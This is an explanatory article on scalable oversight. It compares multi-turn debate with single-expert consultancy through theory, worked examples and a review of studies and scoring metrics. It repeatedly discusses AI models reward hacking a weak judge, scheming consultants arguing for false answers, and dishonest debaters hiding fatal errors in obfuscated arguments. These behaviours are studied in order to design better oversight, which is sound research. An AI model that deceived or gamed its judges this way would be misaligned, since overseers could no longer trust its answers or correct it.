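# How much multi-turn debate adds over a single expert's answer in scalable oversight

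## What debate and consultancy are, and what is being compared

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system that is better at a task than its supervisor. It arises because developers shape AI models largely through reward. In reinforcement learning, a model produces an answer, a person or a program scores it, and training adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A program can score arithmetic by comparing the answer with the right one. But somebody has to judge a research plan, or a large piece of software that other people will maintain, and that judge may be unable to write a better answer or even recognise a good one. The model can then raise its score by giving wrong answers that look right to the judge, as well as by giving right ones.

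Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, ranked tasks by how much help the judge needs. A person can demonstrate some tasks. For others, such as a robot's backflip, the person can't perform the task but can recognise when a machine does it well. In harder cases, an answer has a flaw too subtle for the person to find, though they would see it if someone pointed it out. But the supposed flaw may itself be a mistake, in which case the judge needs someone to point out that mistake, and so on. Irving and colleagues proposed debate for these harder cases and supported the proposal with an analogy to complexity theory, the branch of computer science that ranks problems by how hard they are to solve or check.

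The judge is the person or weaker model that reads what the experts have written and decides which of two answers is right, or whether a single proposed answer is. In consultancy, one expert argues for one answer, and the judge may or may not ask questions. In debate, two AI systems argue before the judge, usually on opposing sides.

Debates take two main forms. In the first, each debater defends one of two ready-made answers, as in Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. In the second, which is common in more recent work, a proposer writes a single answer and argues for it, and a critic assesses or attacks it. Some papers call these two Alice and Bob. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, let the critic agree with the proposer if it found nothing wrong. By contrast, Kenton,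 Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (RLAIF is reinforcement learning in which an AI judge supplies the reward), gave the critic more reward the less the judge believed the proposer. In both forms, a rebuttal is any speech after the first critique that replies to the other side.

Multi-agent debate is a different procedure. As *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) describes it, several models answer a question independently, read one another's answers, revise their own over a few rounds, and then usually choose a final answer by majority vote. There is no judge, and no model gains by exposing another's mistake. The aim is a better answer from the group, whereas research on scalable oversight tests whether an outside judge who knows less than the debaters can tell a good answer from a bad one. *Debate or Vote* attributes most of the benefit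 of multi-agent debate to the voting, which leaves open whether a critic helps a judge.

### One coding problem in both formats

Suppose the task is to write a program that takes a list of whole numbers and returns the largest sum of any run of neighbouring numbers. According to the problem statement, the run must contain at least one number. For the list 4, −1, 5, the right output is 8. An expert model submits a short program that goes through the list once, keeps a running total, records the highest total so far, and resets the running total to zero whenever it turns negative. The program has a bug because it starts the highest total at zero. If every number in the list is negative, no total exceeds zero, so the program returns 0 instead of the least negative number.

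In a consultancy, the expert explains that the program is fast because it reads the list only once, and that the reset keeps a stretch with a negative sum from reducing the sum of the numbers after it. The judge asks how the program handles negative numbers. The expert replies that a negative number lowers the running total, as it should, and works through 4, −1, 5 to get 8. All of this is true, and the judge, who has not thought of a list with no positive numbers, accepts the program. This verdict is a false positive, meaning that it accepts a wrong answer. A sharper judge could have asked about such a list, but only if they already suspected the bug.

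In a debate, the critic opens by asking the judge to try the list −3, −1, −2. The program returns 0, but the correct output is −1. In rebuttal, the proposer argues that 0 is correct because one may choose no numbers. The critic then quotes the line of the problem statement that requires at least one number. The judge checks that line, traces the program through three steps, and rejects the program.

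A careful judge would not have needed the second half of this exchange, because they could have tested the input given in the first message and consulted the problem statement. A less careful judge might have found the proposer's reply persuasive and needed the critic's second speech to see that it was wrong. The value of the later turns therefore depends on the judge. It also depends on the critic, because critics make things up too, as Elasky and colleagues saw in some of their real coding debates. If the program had been correct and the critic's failing input imaginary, the proposer could only have said so in a rebuttal.

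### Voices, turns and four conditions

The consultancy in this example runs over several turns, as did the original. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a baseline for debate. The judge and consultant took turns writing, and the judge decided when to stop. With human experts, consultancies lasted 4.0 rounds on average and debates 2.7, so comparing debate with consultancy does not compare many turns with one. A full debate adds two things to a single expert's bare answer, a second expert and more turns, and either can be added without the other.

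| | No further turns | Further turns |
|---|---|---|
| **One voice** | Answer only: the judge sees the problem and the proposed answer | Answer with defence (consultancy): the expert goes on to argue for the answer, sometimes under questioning |
| **Two voices** | Answer with single critique: the judge also sees one message from the critic | Full debate: rebuttals follow the first critique |

"Debate beats a single expert" means something different in each of the following studies, because they compare different cells of the table or hold different things fixed. Michael and colleagues compared the two right-hand cells, but the judge could stop early, so the number of rounds varied as well as the number of voices. Khan and colleagues fixed both formats at three rounds and 900 words in total, by allowing a consultant 300 words per argument and each debater 150. This keeps the amount of text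 equal, but the judge asked questions in their consultancy and stayed silent until the end in their standard debate. They also ran an interactive debate, in which the judge could speak after each round. The training experiments of Kenton, Janzer and colleagues use the top left cell as their baseline, in which the judge evaluates a solution that nobody defends.

Elasky and colleagues tested all four conditions and kept the proposer's initial answer the same across them, so that any difference in the verdicts comes from what the judge read afterwards. In order, the conditions are the answer only (openings-only consultancy), the answer with its author's defence, the answer with a single critique (openings-only debate), and the full debate with rebuttals. In their 2026 training study, Kenton and colleagues label some of the same conditions by who speaks: A for the solution alone, AB for the solution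 and critique, and ABA when the proposer also gets a rebuttal. A lower baseline is direct question-answering, where the judge tries to solve the problem with no expert involved. It measures how hard the task is for the judge, which is not quite the same as how hard an answer is to check.

The ladder is not perfectly cumulative. The single critique does not include the proposer's later defence, so stepping up from the second rung to the third swaps one kind of speech for another. This matters for reading results. Write *A* for the judge's score with the answer only, *C* for the score with a defence, *K* for the score with a single critique and *F* for the score with a full debate. Then debate's lead over consultancy splits into three parts:

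*F* − *C* = (*K* − *A*) + (*F* − *K*) − (*C* − *A*)

The first bracket is the effect of the critic's first message, the second is the effect of everything said after it, and the third is the effect of an unopposed defence. Suppose, as an invented example, that the judge gives the right verdict on 70 answers in 100 when it sees only the answer, 65 after an unopposed defence (consultancy), 80 after the critic's first message, and 80 after a full debate. Debate then leads consultancy by 15 points. Ten of those points come from the critic's first message, none from the rebuttals, and five from the consultant's defence making the judge less accurate than it was with the answer alone. If a study reports only the 15-point lead, readers can't tell this case from one in which the rebuttals account for the whole lead.

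### Training, inference and three kinds of success

Debate was first proposed as a way to train AI systems. In the game Irving and colleagues described, two agents see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements until they reach a limit. A judge then picks a winner, and one side's gain is the other's loss. The agents learn by playing against copies of themselves, as programs have learned Go. After training, they can state their answers without arguing, because the purpose of the argument was to shape how they answer. Language models in 2018 were too weak to test the idea, as Quanta Magazine recounts, so the proposal rested on conceptual arguments and a toy experiment with images of handwritten digits.

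Once models could argue well enough in prose, researchers mostly tested debate at inference time, prompting existing models to play the roles and recording the judge's verdicts without updating any model's weights. Some early studies tried to train debaters, but the larger comparisons did not. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) describes its inference-only experiments as a proxy for how useful debate would be as a source of training signal. This is a sensible first test, since a judge who can't tell good answers from bad is unlikely to train a model well. But it doesn't show how training affects the judge's errors. A model in training tries many kinds of answer and learns to give the ones the judge rewards, including those that exploit the judge's blind spots, which is known as reward hacking. A judge who makes few mistakes on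 a model's current answers may therefore make many on the answers the model learns to give later.

This is one reason to keep three outcomes apart when reading any claim that debate "works".

Researchers most often report the accuracy of the judge's verdicts. This is also the easiest outcome to measure when they know the true answers to the tasks and the judge doesn't.

A second outcome is the accuracy of the proposer's answers after training. Arcadia Alignment's *debate with self play best of n optimization*, a 2026 research note, treats this as the final measure of debate training and says that it need not track the accuracy of the judge. The gap between the two can be large. Suppose that four in five of a proposer's answers are right, and that a harsh judge accepts 30 per cent of the right ones and 5 per cent of the wrong ones. Only 43 per cent of this judge's verdicts are correct, which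 is worse than tossing a coin. Yet a right answer is six times as likely as a wrong one to earn the reward, so training would still push the proposer towards right answers. A judge who accepted everything would score 80 per cent on the same set and teach the proposer nothing. (These figures are invented too, and they describe only the start of training, before the proposer has adapted to the judge.)

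The honesty of the debaters is a third outcome. Irving and colleagues hoped that well-trained debaters would both try to tell the truth in the most convincing way they could. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, of the Google DeepMind team behind the 2026 training study, ask for less. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, they liken the critic to a defence attorney who argues the case whatever the facts. They accept that the critic may lie, as long as its pressure leaves the proposer with correct and well-behaved answers, and at deployment they keep only the proposer's first response. This is reasonable for training, where the critic's speeches have no use afterwards. It carries over less well to inference time, when someone runs a debate to decide whether to accept a particular answer and relies partly on what the critic says.

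## Why more turns should help in theory

Irving and colleagues made their analogy with complexity theory precise by replacing the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of its input's length. They then worked out which yes-or-no questions this judge can answer with help from debaters who have unlimited computing power and play to win.

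Without help, the judge can answer the questions in P, the class of problems that polynomial-time algorithms can solve. With a written argument from one expert, the judge can answer the questions in NP, where every true "yes" has a proof that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. In symbols, the answer is yes if ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*), meaning that some argument *x* makes the judge *H* accept the claim *q*.

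A critic's reply adds a second quantifier. The answer is yes if ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*), meaning the proposer has an argument *x* that the judge accepts whatever the critic says in *y*. Questions of this form make up the class Σ₂P. One example is whether a smaller logic circuit could produce the same outputs as a given one. The proposer offers a smaller circuit, and the critic looks for an input on which the two differ.

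Each further speech adds another quantifier, either "there is" or "for all". If the number of speeches can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of questions that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Perfect play in a game of Go with a limit on turns is in this class. Irving and colleagues proved that for every PSPACE question there is a polynomial-time judge with whom optimal play gives the right answer. The proof is short because any PSPACE question can be rewritten as a chain of alternating quantifiers, and such a chain describes a debate. Most theorists believe that each added quantifier enlarges the class of questions debate can answer, though nobody has proved even that P and PSPACE differ.

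A debate can be much shorter than the full case for an answer because the debaters choose a single line of argument to follow. In Irving and colleagues' example, one debater recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other recommends Bali, which the judge prefers. The first replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge's opinion could change with each speech, so stopping one speech early could produce the wrong verdict.

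### A thousand receipts

Suppose a proposer claims that 1,024 receipts add up to £50,100, when the true total is £50,000. The judge has time for some simple sums and a look at one receipt. The proposer must state a subtotal for each half of the pile, and the two must add up to the claimed total. The proposer gives £24,000 for the first 512 receipts and £26,100 for the rest.

Since the total is wrong, at least one subtotal must be wrong. The critic has added up the receipts and challenges the second half. The proposer now has to divide £26,100 between two lots of 256 receipts, and again at least one figure must be false. Each exchange halves the disputed pile, and after ten exchanges it is down to one receipt, which the proposer says is for £148. The judge looks at it and sees £48. An honest proposer is safe under the same rules because every subtotal is right, whichever half the critic picks.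 Irving and colleagues describe the same procedure for counting the prime numbers below some limit.

If this debate stopped after three exchanges, 128 receipts would still be in dispute. But doubling the number of receipts would add only one exchange, and twenty exchanges are enough for more than a million receipts.

If the proposer instead lists all 1,024 amounts at the start, with a running total beside each, one critique is enough. The critic names line 700, the judge compares that line with the receipt, and no rebuttal can change the receipt. The critic gives the judge the same amount of information as before, since picking one line out of 1,024 takes ten binary digits, as do ten choices between two halves. The extra exchanges reduce how much the proposer writes, from 1,024 lines to 20 subtotals. One compromise is to put 32 subtotals in each message, which takes two exchanges because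 32 × 32 = 1,024.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) generalizes the pointing strategy into a theorem. It defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must read, from the input and the transcript together, to reach the right verdict. If a circuit of *s* logic gates can compute the answer, log₂ *s* + 3 bits are enough. The proposer writes down the output of every gate, and the critic names one gate whose output is wrong. The judge reads that name, the gate's output and its two inputs. For a million gates, this comes to about 23 bits.

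They also prove that, for essentially every problem debate can decide, the judge only has to read a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of the input's length. If the answer depends on every bit of the input, no debate can make that number grow more slowly. These results limit only how much the judge reads. The transcript itself may be enormous, and the theorems assume debaters with unlimited computing power.

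In theory, rebuttals should matter when the full argument is too long to write down and the critic has to draw out the relevant part piece by piece, or when the judge can't check the critic's first point directly. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example from code review. The critic says that a function returns the wrong value, and the proposer traces through the code to show that it doesn't. The critic objects that the trace misdescribes a library function, and the proposer cites the library's documentation. The critic then points out that the production system runs a different version of the library, which the judge can quickly check. But if the critic can start with an error the judge can verify, such as a short input on which a program plainly fails, later turns should add very little.

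### Why one expert might not be enough

In 1992 Adi Shamir proved IP = PSPACE, which means that a polynomial-time judge can also solve every PSPACE problem by putting randomly chosen questions to a single untrusted prover, with only a small chance of error. This arrangement resembles consultancy in which the judge asks questions. Debate's ability to reach PSPACE is therefore not, on its own, a reason to add a second debater.

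The better reason is that nobody can write down human judgement as an explicit computation. Shamir's method requires the problem to be stated that way so that the judge can turn it into algebra and test it at random points. Theorists therefore model human judgement as a black box, or oracle, which answers questions but can't be inspected. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) note in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that IP = PSPACE is false when computations can consult such an oracle. Debate's version of the result still holds, as Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) acknowledge in *How to Avoid Debate*.

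Chen and colleagues nevertheless want to do without the second debater, because debate assumes two equally able models, one of them truthful. They prove that one prover is enough if the conclusion would still hold with a small fraction of the human's answers wrong, or if the black box has a particular algebraic structure. In the first case, random spot checks can replace the critic. If a false conclusion about the receipts required misreporting at least a tenth of them, thirty random checks would miss every misreported receipt only about 4 per cent of the time. A critic who knows where to look is far more useful when the conclusion is an exact total, because a single wrong receipt makes the total false and a random check has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding it.

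Even in theory, more turns don't automatically improve verdicts if the judge makes mistakes. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyses a person questioning one model and rejecting its claim as soon as a check fails. Each added check makes it harder for a false claim to get through, but it also gives the person another chance to reject a true one by mistake. If the person wrongly fails 2 per cent of the checks that should pass, they will reject a true claim about 45 per cent of the time over thirty checks.

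### What the argument assumes

Irving and colleagues didn't expect practical machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE. The argument carries over to people and language models only if both debaters play close to optimally. In the receipts example, a critic who challenges the correct half even once will end up at a correct receipt and lose.

The judge also has to be reliable on small claims, since the verdict may depend on only one of them, and human judges may not be. Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether it fits what one already believes. Two debaters might agree on a true premise that the judge refuses to accept, and then neither would have a reason to argue for it.

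Finally, a lie has to be harder to defend than to refute. Irving and colleagues call this the central claim behind debate and say that whether it holds in a given setting is an empirical question. The claim is easy to believe for receipts, because the critic can add up either half as easily as the proposer can. It is much less obvious when the critic knows that an answer is wrong but can't tell where the argument for it fails.

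### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano reported this problem in *Debate update* (2020), after running debates with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often make an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, and they had no fix.

The standard illustration uses a large number that is the product of two secret primes. A fast test shows that the number isn't prime, but no known method finds its factors efficiently. A dishonest proposer claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. Both debaters know that at least one of these statements is false, but neither knows which. When the critic picks a range, the proposer divides it again. If the critic has to guess between two halves ten times, and only one final piece contains an error, the chance of reaching it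 is 1 in 1,024. Extra turns don't help, because the critic has no good way to choose a range at each one.

The judge also cannot reject an argument just because the critic claims it has a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest critic could make the same claim about a correct argument.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) avoid the difficulty with doubly-efficient debate, in which the proposer writes out every step in a form that a person could check and the critic points to one bad step. They prove that the honest side can win in polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and that the number of human judgements needed doesn't grow with the length of the argument. In its simplest form, the debate is a single critique of a very long answer.

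A second version of the protocol allows for disagreement among people. In the paper's example, a model reviews research on caffeine and learning and must decide which studies are too flawed to include. It estimates that three-quarters of human raters would call a particular study flawed. If the critic disputes this, the judge asks some raters and compares the result with the estimate. In this version, the number of human judgements stays constant only if small changes in people's answers can't add up to a large change in the conclusion.

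The weakness is the length of the written argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a model may be able to reach an answer in relatively few steps of its own, while an argument that humans could check would be far too long to produce. The debaters would then have to go back to breaking claims into parts, and the obfuscation problem would return.

In prover-estimator debate, the proposer still divides a claim into subclaims, but the critic only has to estimate the probability that each is true. The proposer then picks a subclaim, says whether the critic's probability is too high or too low, and gets a reward if this is right. Suppose one of *q* subclaims is false and nobody knows which. The critic gives each a 1/*q* chance of being false. Whichever one the proposer picks is probably true, so the critic's estimate is off by only 1/*q* and the proposer gets very little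 reward. The proposer can therefore no longer win by hiding an error that neither side can find.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that in this game, an honest proposer who can answer every subclaim, and whose argument is stable, can secure a positive expected payoff against any critic. They also prove that for any dishonest proposer, some critic using moderately more computation can keep the proposer's payoff low on average over many questions, though not necessarily on each one.

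Stability means that small doubts about the parts can't create a large doubt about the whole. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being flipped, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being flipped. Take the claim that most studies of a drug find it effective, when two-thirds of them do. Overturning that majority requires flipping a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones, so ρ is 4. In an argument that fails if any one of *q* steps is wrong, ρ is *q*. The protocol can therefore reject correct arguments of this fragile kind, including many mathematical proofs, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking those by computer instead. (Their definition of stability dates from a July 2026 revision, which repaired an error in the original main theorem.)

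*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol with stronger guarantees for the same class of problems. The critic can win by showing that the proposer's argument is too sensitive to errors in its parts. Otherwise, the critic picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If the original claim is false, a single debate of *d* levels catches the proposer with probability at least 1/ρ*ᵈ*. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1 in 64, so the judge needs many repetitions to be confident. But the guarantee holds for every individual question, and honesty is the best strategy for each side whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol for these problems can do substantially better when human judgement is a black box.

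### From protocols to ordinary debates

Most experiments with language models use much looser debates, often of only two or three rounds. Debaters don't have to commit to subclaims that together settle the answer, so they can change the subject or answer only the easier objections. In the game Irving and colleagues had in mind, a debater who switches arguments loses, and refuting one of the opponent's points is enough to win. They suspected that human judges would find this rule unintuitive.

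The lack of commitment is probably a more serious gap than the small number of rounds. Two exchanges can settle the receipts case if each message contains 32 subtotals, whereas ten rounds of general argument about the total might never get to an individual receipt. Irving and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits gives some evidence that commitment matters. Two debaters, one honest and one lying, took turns revealing six pixels of a hidden image to a judge. The honest debater won 88.9 per cent of games when the liar had to name a false digit at the start, but 74.4 per cent without this commitment, when any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar.

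In the prover-estimator paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend that experiments follow the theory more closely by giving the two debaters different jobs and asking for explicit probabilities. They also recommend training the critic several times for each update to the proposer, so that the proposer always faces a strong opponent. Elasky and colleagues, whose debaters already had different jobs, say they test only whether debate gives a weaker judge a more accurate signal of which answers are correct, which is one narrow prerequisite for safe debate training. The theorems could still be right even if rebuttals add little in experiments like these, because the debaters were not following the rules that make each extra turn narrow the dispute.

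## How the single-expert baseline is built and scored

Debate's lead over consultancy is the difference between their scores, so a low consultancy score can produce it as easily as a high debate score. The consultancy score depends largely on who picks the answer the consultant defends.

In assigned consultancy, the experimenters choose which answer the consultant argues for, and half the time they choose the wrong one. In their 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues ran each question twice, once with a consultant arguing for the right answer and once for the wrong one. They meant this to simulate a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's ratings of a model's answers supply the reward. If the raters can't tell right answers from wrong ones, training doesn't reward the model more for right answers, and on a question with two options it might do no better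 than chance.

A capable model is usually right when it chooses its own answer. Kenton and colleagues' consultant model chose correctly on 84 per cent of the text questions that came without a hidden source. Suppose a judge sides with the consultant 80 per cent of the time, whether or not the consultant is right. If the consultant is assigned the right answer half the time, the judge is right on 80 per cent of those questions and 20 per cent of the others, which averages 50 per cent. If the consultant chooses its answer and is right 84 per cent of the time, the same judge scores about 70 per cent. A debate that brought the judge to 65 per cent would beat assigned consultancy by 15 points and lose to consultancy with a chosen answer by 5, though the judge is equally gullible in both. Kenton and colleagues call assigned consultancy a weak baseline for this reason.

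### Letting the expert choose

Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, proposed letting the expert choose its answer even if the expert may be scheming, meaning that it has hidden aims and might try to mislead. In training, the expert picks an answer and writes a justification, and its reward is a trusted non-expert's estimate of how likely the answer is to be right. After training, users take the expert's choice as the answer.

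Suppose the expert knows how convincing a case it could make for each side. If its best case for the right answer is more convincing than its best case for the wrong one, arguing for the wrong one earns it less reward, so training pushes even a scheming expert to argue for the right answer. Assigned consultancy can do better only when the case for the right answer isn't more convincing. It may then be right half the time, but as Roger points out, anyone who knew they were in that situation could do as well by guessing.

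Roger also argued that open consultancy can beat debate when the judge is erratic. If arguments for the right answer score 5 points higher with the judge on average, but each score also varies randomly with a standard deviation of 30 points, the right side of a debate scores higher only about 55 per cent of the time. A consultant who has learned the averages but can't predict the random part always does best by arguing for the right answer. Roger's version of this example assumes that putting two arguments side by side doesn't change how convincing either is, and Roger calls its assumptions somewhat unrealistic. Open consultancy also has an advantage in long calculations, because the consultant can do the calculation first and then defend the result, while a debater with an assigned side would do honest working that supports the opponent half the time.

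Akbir Khan, first author of the 2024 study of persuasive debaters, rejected the assumption about side-by-side arguments. He could write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational. A judge who reads one at a time might accept either, but a judge who compares them has to choose. If the false argument is more convincing, a scheming consultant who chooses its own side will always argue for it, which is worse than choosing at random. Roger agreed that open consultancy would probably do less well than debate with very capable AIs, but thought it an open empirical question when and on which tasks this starts to matter.

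In the same discussion, one of the researchers behind the earlier consultancy experiments defended the even split. If the consultant is right 90 per cent of the time, a judge can score 90 per cent by deferring to it without supervising it at all, which leaves little room for one method to outperform another. Even odds give every method the same starting point. Roger accepted assigned consultancy as a "debugging baseline" for people trying to make debate work. But people deciding how to use an expert they don't trust need to know whether debate beats the best alternative, and the open version tests that better.

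### Right and wrong open consultants

Kenton and colleagues compared the two baselines without generating new transcripts. For open consultancy, they kept only the consultancies in which the assigned answer matched the one the consultant model gave when asked directly. For open debate, they reused the existing debates and labelled the debater defending the model's own answer as the protagonist, while the other debater still had to oppose that answer.

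Debate had beaten assigned consultancy across the tasks, but it was less accurate than open consultancy on questions with hidden evidence. On the other tasks, the strongest judge was about equally accurate with either method, and weaker judges did worse with debate.

Yet the judges believed an open consultant about equally often whether it was right or wrong. The high accuracy therefore came from the consultant's being right most of the time, and not from the judge's noticing when it was wrong. In open debate, judges followed the protagonist less often. They did slightly worse when the protagonist was right and much better when it was wrong. Kenton and colleagues concluded that training a model on a weak judge's verdicts in consultancy risks amplifying the model's existing mistakes. (They revised the open-consultancy accuracies upwards in July 2024, and the conference version of the study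 keeps this finding.)

Part of the weakness may come from the questions, since those the consultant gets wrong are probably harder than average and the judge is likely to struggle with them too. The experiment also doesn't test Roger's main claim, because nobody trained the consultant to be convincing and then checked which side it chose. In a comment on Kenton and colleagues' post about the study, Roger was unsurprised by the result and described open consultancy as a way to find out what a model believes, which can't catch the model's own errors.

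Elasky and colleagues adopted open consultancy as their main baseline because it lacks a critic but doesn't force the expert to defend a falsehood. It is harder to beat. In earlier experiments where all participants chose their own positions, Elasky and Nakasako found that debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions.

### Two experts who never meet

A single consultant gives the judge only one side. Debate adds the other side and also lets the two experts respond to each other. Double consultancy separates these effects by having two experts argue for opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches. The judge reads both before deciding. In a hypothetical example, a judge answers 60% of questions correctly after assigned consultancy, 74% after double consultancy and 76% after debate. Of debate's 16-point lead over assigned consultancy, 14 points come from hearing both sides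 and 2 from the exchange between the experts.

If a debate has one round and both debaters write at the same time, neither has seen the other's speech, so the transcript looks just like a double consultancy. Any difference in the verdicts then has to come from how the experts were prompted or trained. Double consultancy works less well as a control with open consultants, since both may choose the same answer and the judge would then see arguments for only one side. Elasky and colleagues used a second, independent consultant in preliminary tests for another purpose, to see whether debate's advantage would shrink once consultancy had as much computing power for generating answers as debate did.

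### How much better the truth does

In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue that the accuracy of the judge's verdicts is the wrong measure. They imagine a protocol called OpenTrust, in which the expert chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. On a sample of grade-school maths problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the right answer over 90 per cent of the time. OpenTrust would therefore be more accurate than most protocols with a weak judge, even though it provides no oversight.

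Their alternative, the agent score difference, compares two runs on the same question. The expert argues for the true answer in one and the false answer in the other, and each time the judge states the probability that the expert's answer is right. If these probabilities are *p*ₜ for the true answer and *p*ᶠ for the false one, then

agent score difference = log *p*ₜ − log *p*ᶠ

A judge who gives the truthful expert 0.8 and the lying one 0.6 produces a difference of 0.29 between the natural logs of those scores. OpenTrust scores zero, because the judge believes both completely. The measure requires no assumption about how often a consultant would choose to lie, so it avoids the argument over assigned and open consultancy.

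Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested this measure on 100 maths problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and stronger models as the experts, some of them with a calculator. They used a version based on squared errors, which ranges from −2 to 2. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, and consultancy, in which the judge questioned the expert, scored between 0.28 and 0.37. The judge scored 1.24 with no help and 1.23 after reading a single argument that it couldn't question. Debate therefore beat consultancy by about one point, but beat the unaided judge by less than 0.2.

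Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that questioning the consultant made the judge easier to manipulate. The instructions may also have contributed, because only the consultants were told that their arguments didn't have to be correct. More generally, the method needs models that can lie well on request. If a model argues weakly for false answers, every protocol will seem to favour the truth.

### Four ways to score a judge

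When right and wrong answers are equally common, accuracy is a reasonable score, because a judge who accepts every answer gets only 50 per cent. When experts choose their own answers and are usually right, the same judge scores much higher. The table below, a confusion matrix, shows one judge's verdicts on 100 hypothetical answers.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **70 right answers** | 63 | 7 |
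| **30 wrong answers** | 18 | 12 |

The judge's accuracy is 75 per cent, the share of all verdicts that are correct (63 + 12). Accepting everything would have scored 70.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of right answers the judge accepts and the share of wrong answers it rejects. This judge accepts 90 per cent of the right answers and rejects 40 per cent of the wrong ones, so its balanced accuracy is 65 per cent. Youden's J is the share of right answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted, here 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. The two measures contain the same information, since J is twice the balanced accuracy minus one.

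If the proposer is trained with one point of reward for each acceptance, J is also the average reward for a right answer minus the average reward for a wrong one. The harsh judge imagined earlier was only 43 per cent accurate but has a J of 0.25 (0.30 − 0.05).

An F1 score combines two things for one kind of verdict: how often the verdict is correct when the judge gives it (precision) and how many of the relevant answers it catches (recall). It is the harmonic mean of the two, which works out as

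F1 = 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

The score is 126 ÷ (126 + 18 + 7) = 0.834 for acceptances and 24 ÷ (24 + 7 + 18) = 0.490 for rejections. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the two, 0.662.

| | The judge above | A judge who accepts everything |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75% | 70% |
| Balanced accuracy | 65% | 50% |
| Youden's J | 0.30 | 0 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.662 | 0.412 |

Elasky and colleagues report macro-F1 because judges tend to agree with a consultant. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about the same research, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) give the example of a proposer who is right 60.8 per cent of the time. A judge that always agrees has an accuracy of 60.8 per cent. Its F1 for acceptances is 2 × 0.608 ÷ 1.608 = 0.756, its F1 for rejections is zero because it never rejects an answer, and its macro-F1 is 0.378. They present this as how Claude Opus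 4.5 behaved when judging consultancies by Claude Opus 4.6. But they measured a macro-F1 of 0.615 for that judge, so it must have rejected some answers.

### The dispute over macro-F1

Julian Michael, first author of the 2023 study of human debates, objected in a comment on the post that macro-F1 could favour debate unfairly. It gives higher scores to judges who accept and reject in more even proportions, and judges accept more often in consultancy. For example, if half the answers are right and two judges guess at random, a judge who accepts half of them has a macro-F1 of 0.5, while one who accepts 90 per cent has a macro-F1 of 0.405. (Michael gave the second figure as 0.18, which overstates the problem.) Both judges have a balanced accuracy of 50 per cent.

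Elasky and colleagues acknowledged that a difference in acceptance rates could affect the scores, and checked by how much. In their coding experiment with two Qwen3.5 models, the proposer was right 73.7 per cent of the time. The judge accepted 79.0 per cent of answers after debate and 86.4 per cent after consultancy. Random judges with those acceptance rates would have macro-F1 scores of 0.498 and 0.487, a gap of 1.1 points. The measured gap was 14.1 points, so the difference in acceptance rates explains very little of it.

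They also recalculated the results with Youden's J. Debate's lead remained statistically significant in all five debater-judge pairings where macro-F1 had shown a benefit, but its size changed. This table gives debate's lead over open consultancy in percentage points.

| Task | Debater / judge | Macro-F1 | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 14.0 | 10.8 |
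| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 10.9 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 14.1 | 14.3 | 7.6 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 15.5 | 6.3 | 2.5 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 6.4 | 5.8 | 5.0 |

In three further pairings, debate made no significant difference to accuracy or balanced accuracy.

The first maths row shows how far the measures can diverge. Macro-F1 climbs quickly when a judge who hardly ever rejects anything starts to reject a little more. With 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, a judge who accepts all the right answers and rejects two of the wrong ones has a macro-F1 of 0.54. If the judge rejects five wrong answers and one right one instead, macro-F1 rises by almost 11 points, balanced accuracy by 7 and accuracy by 2. Debate raised all three scores in the five pairings, but a 15-point gain in macro-F1 is not comparable with a 15-point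 gain in accuracy from an older study. Balanced accuracy or J is more useful for anyone who plans to use the verdicts as a reward, since neither changes merely because the proposer is right more often.

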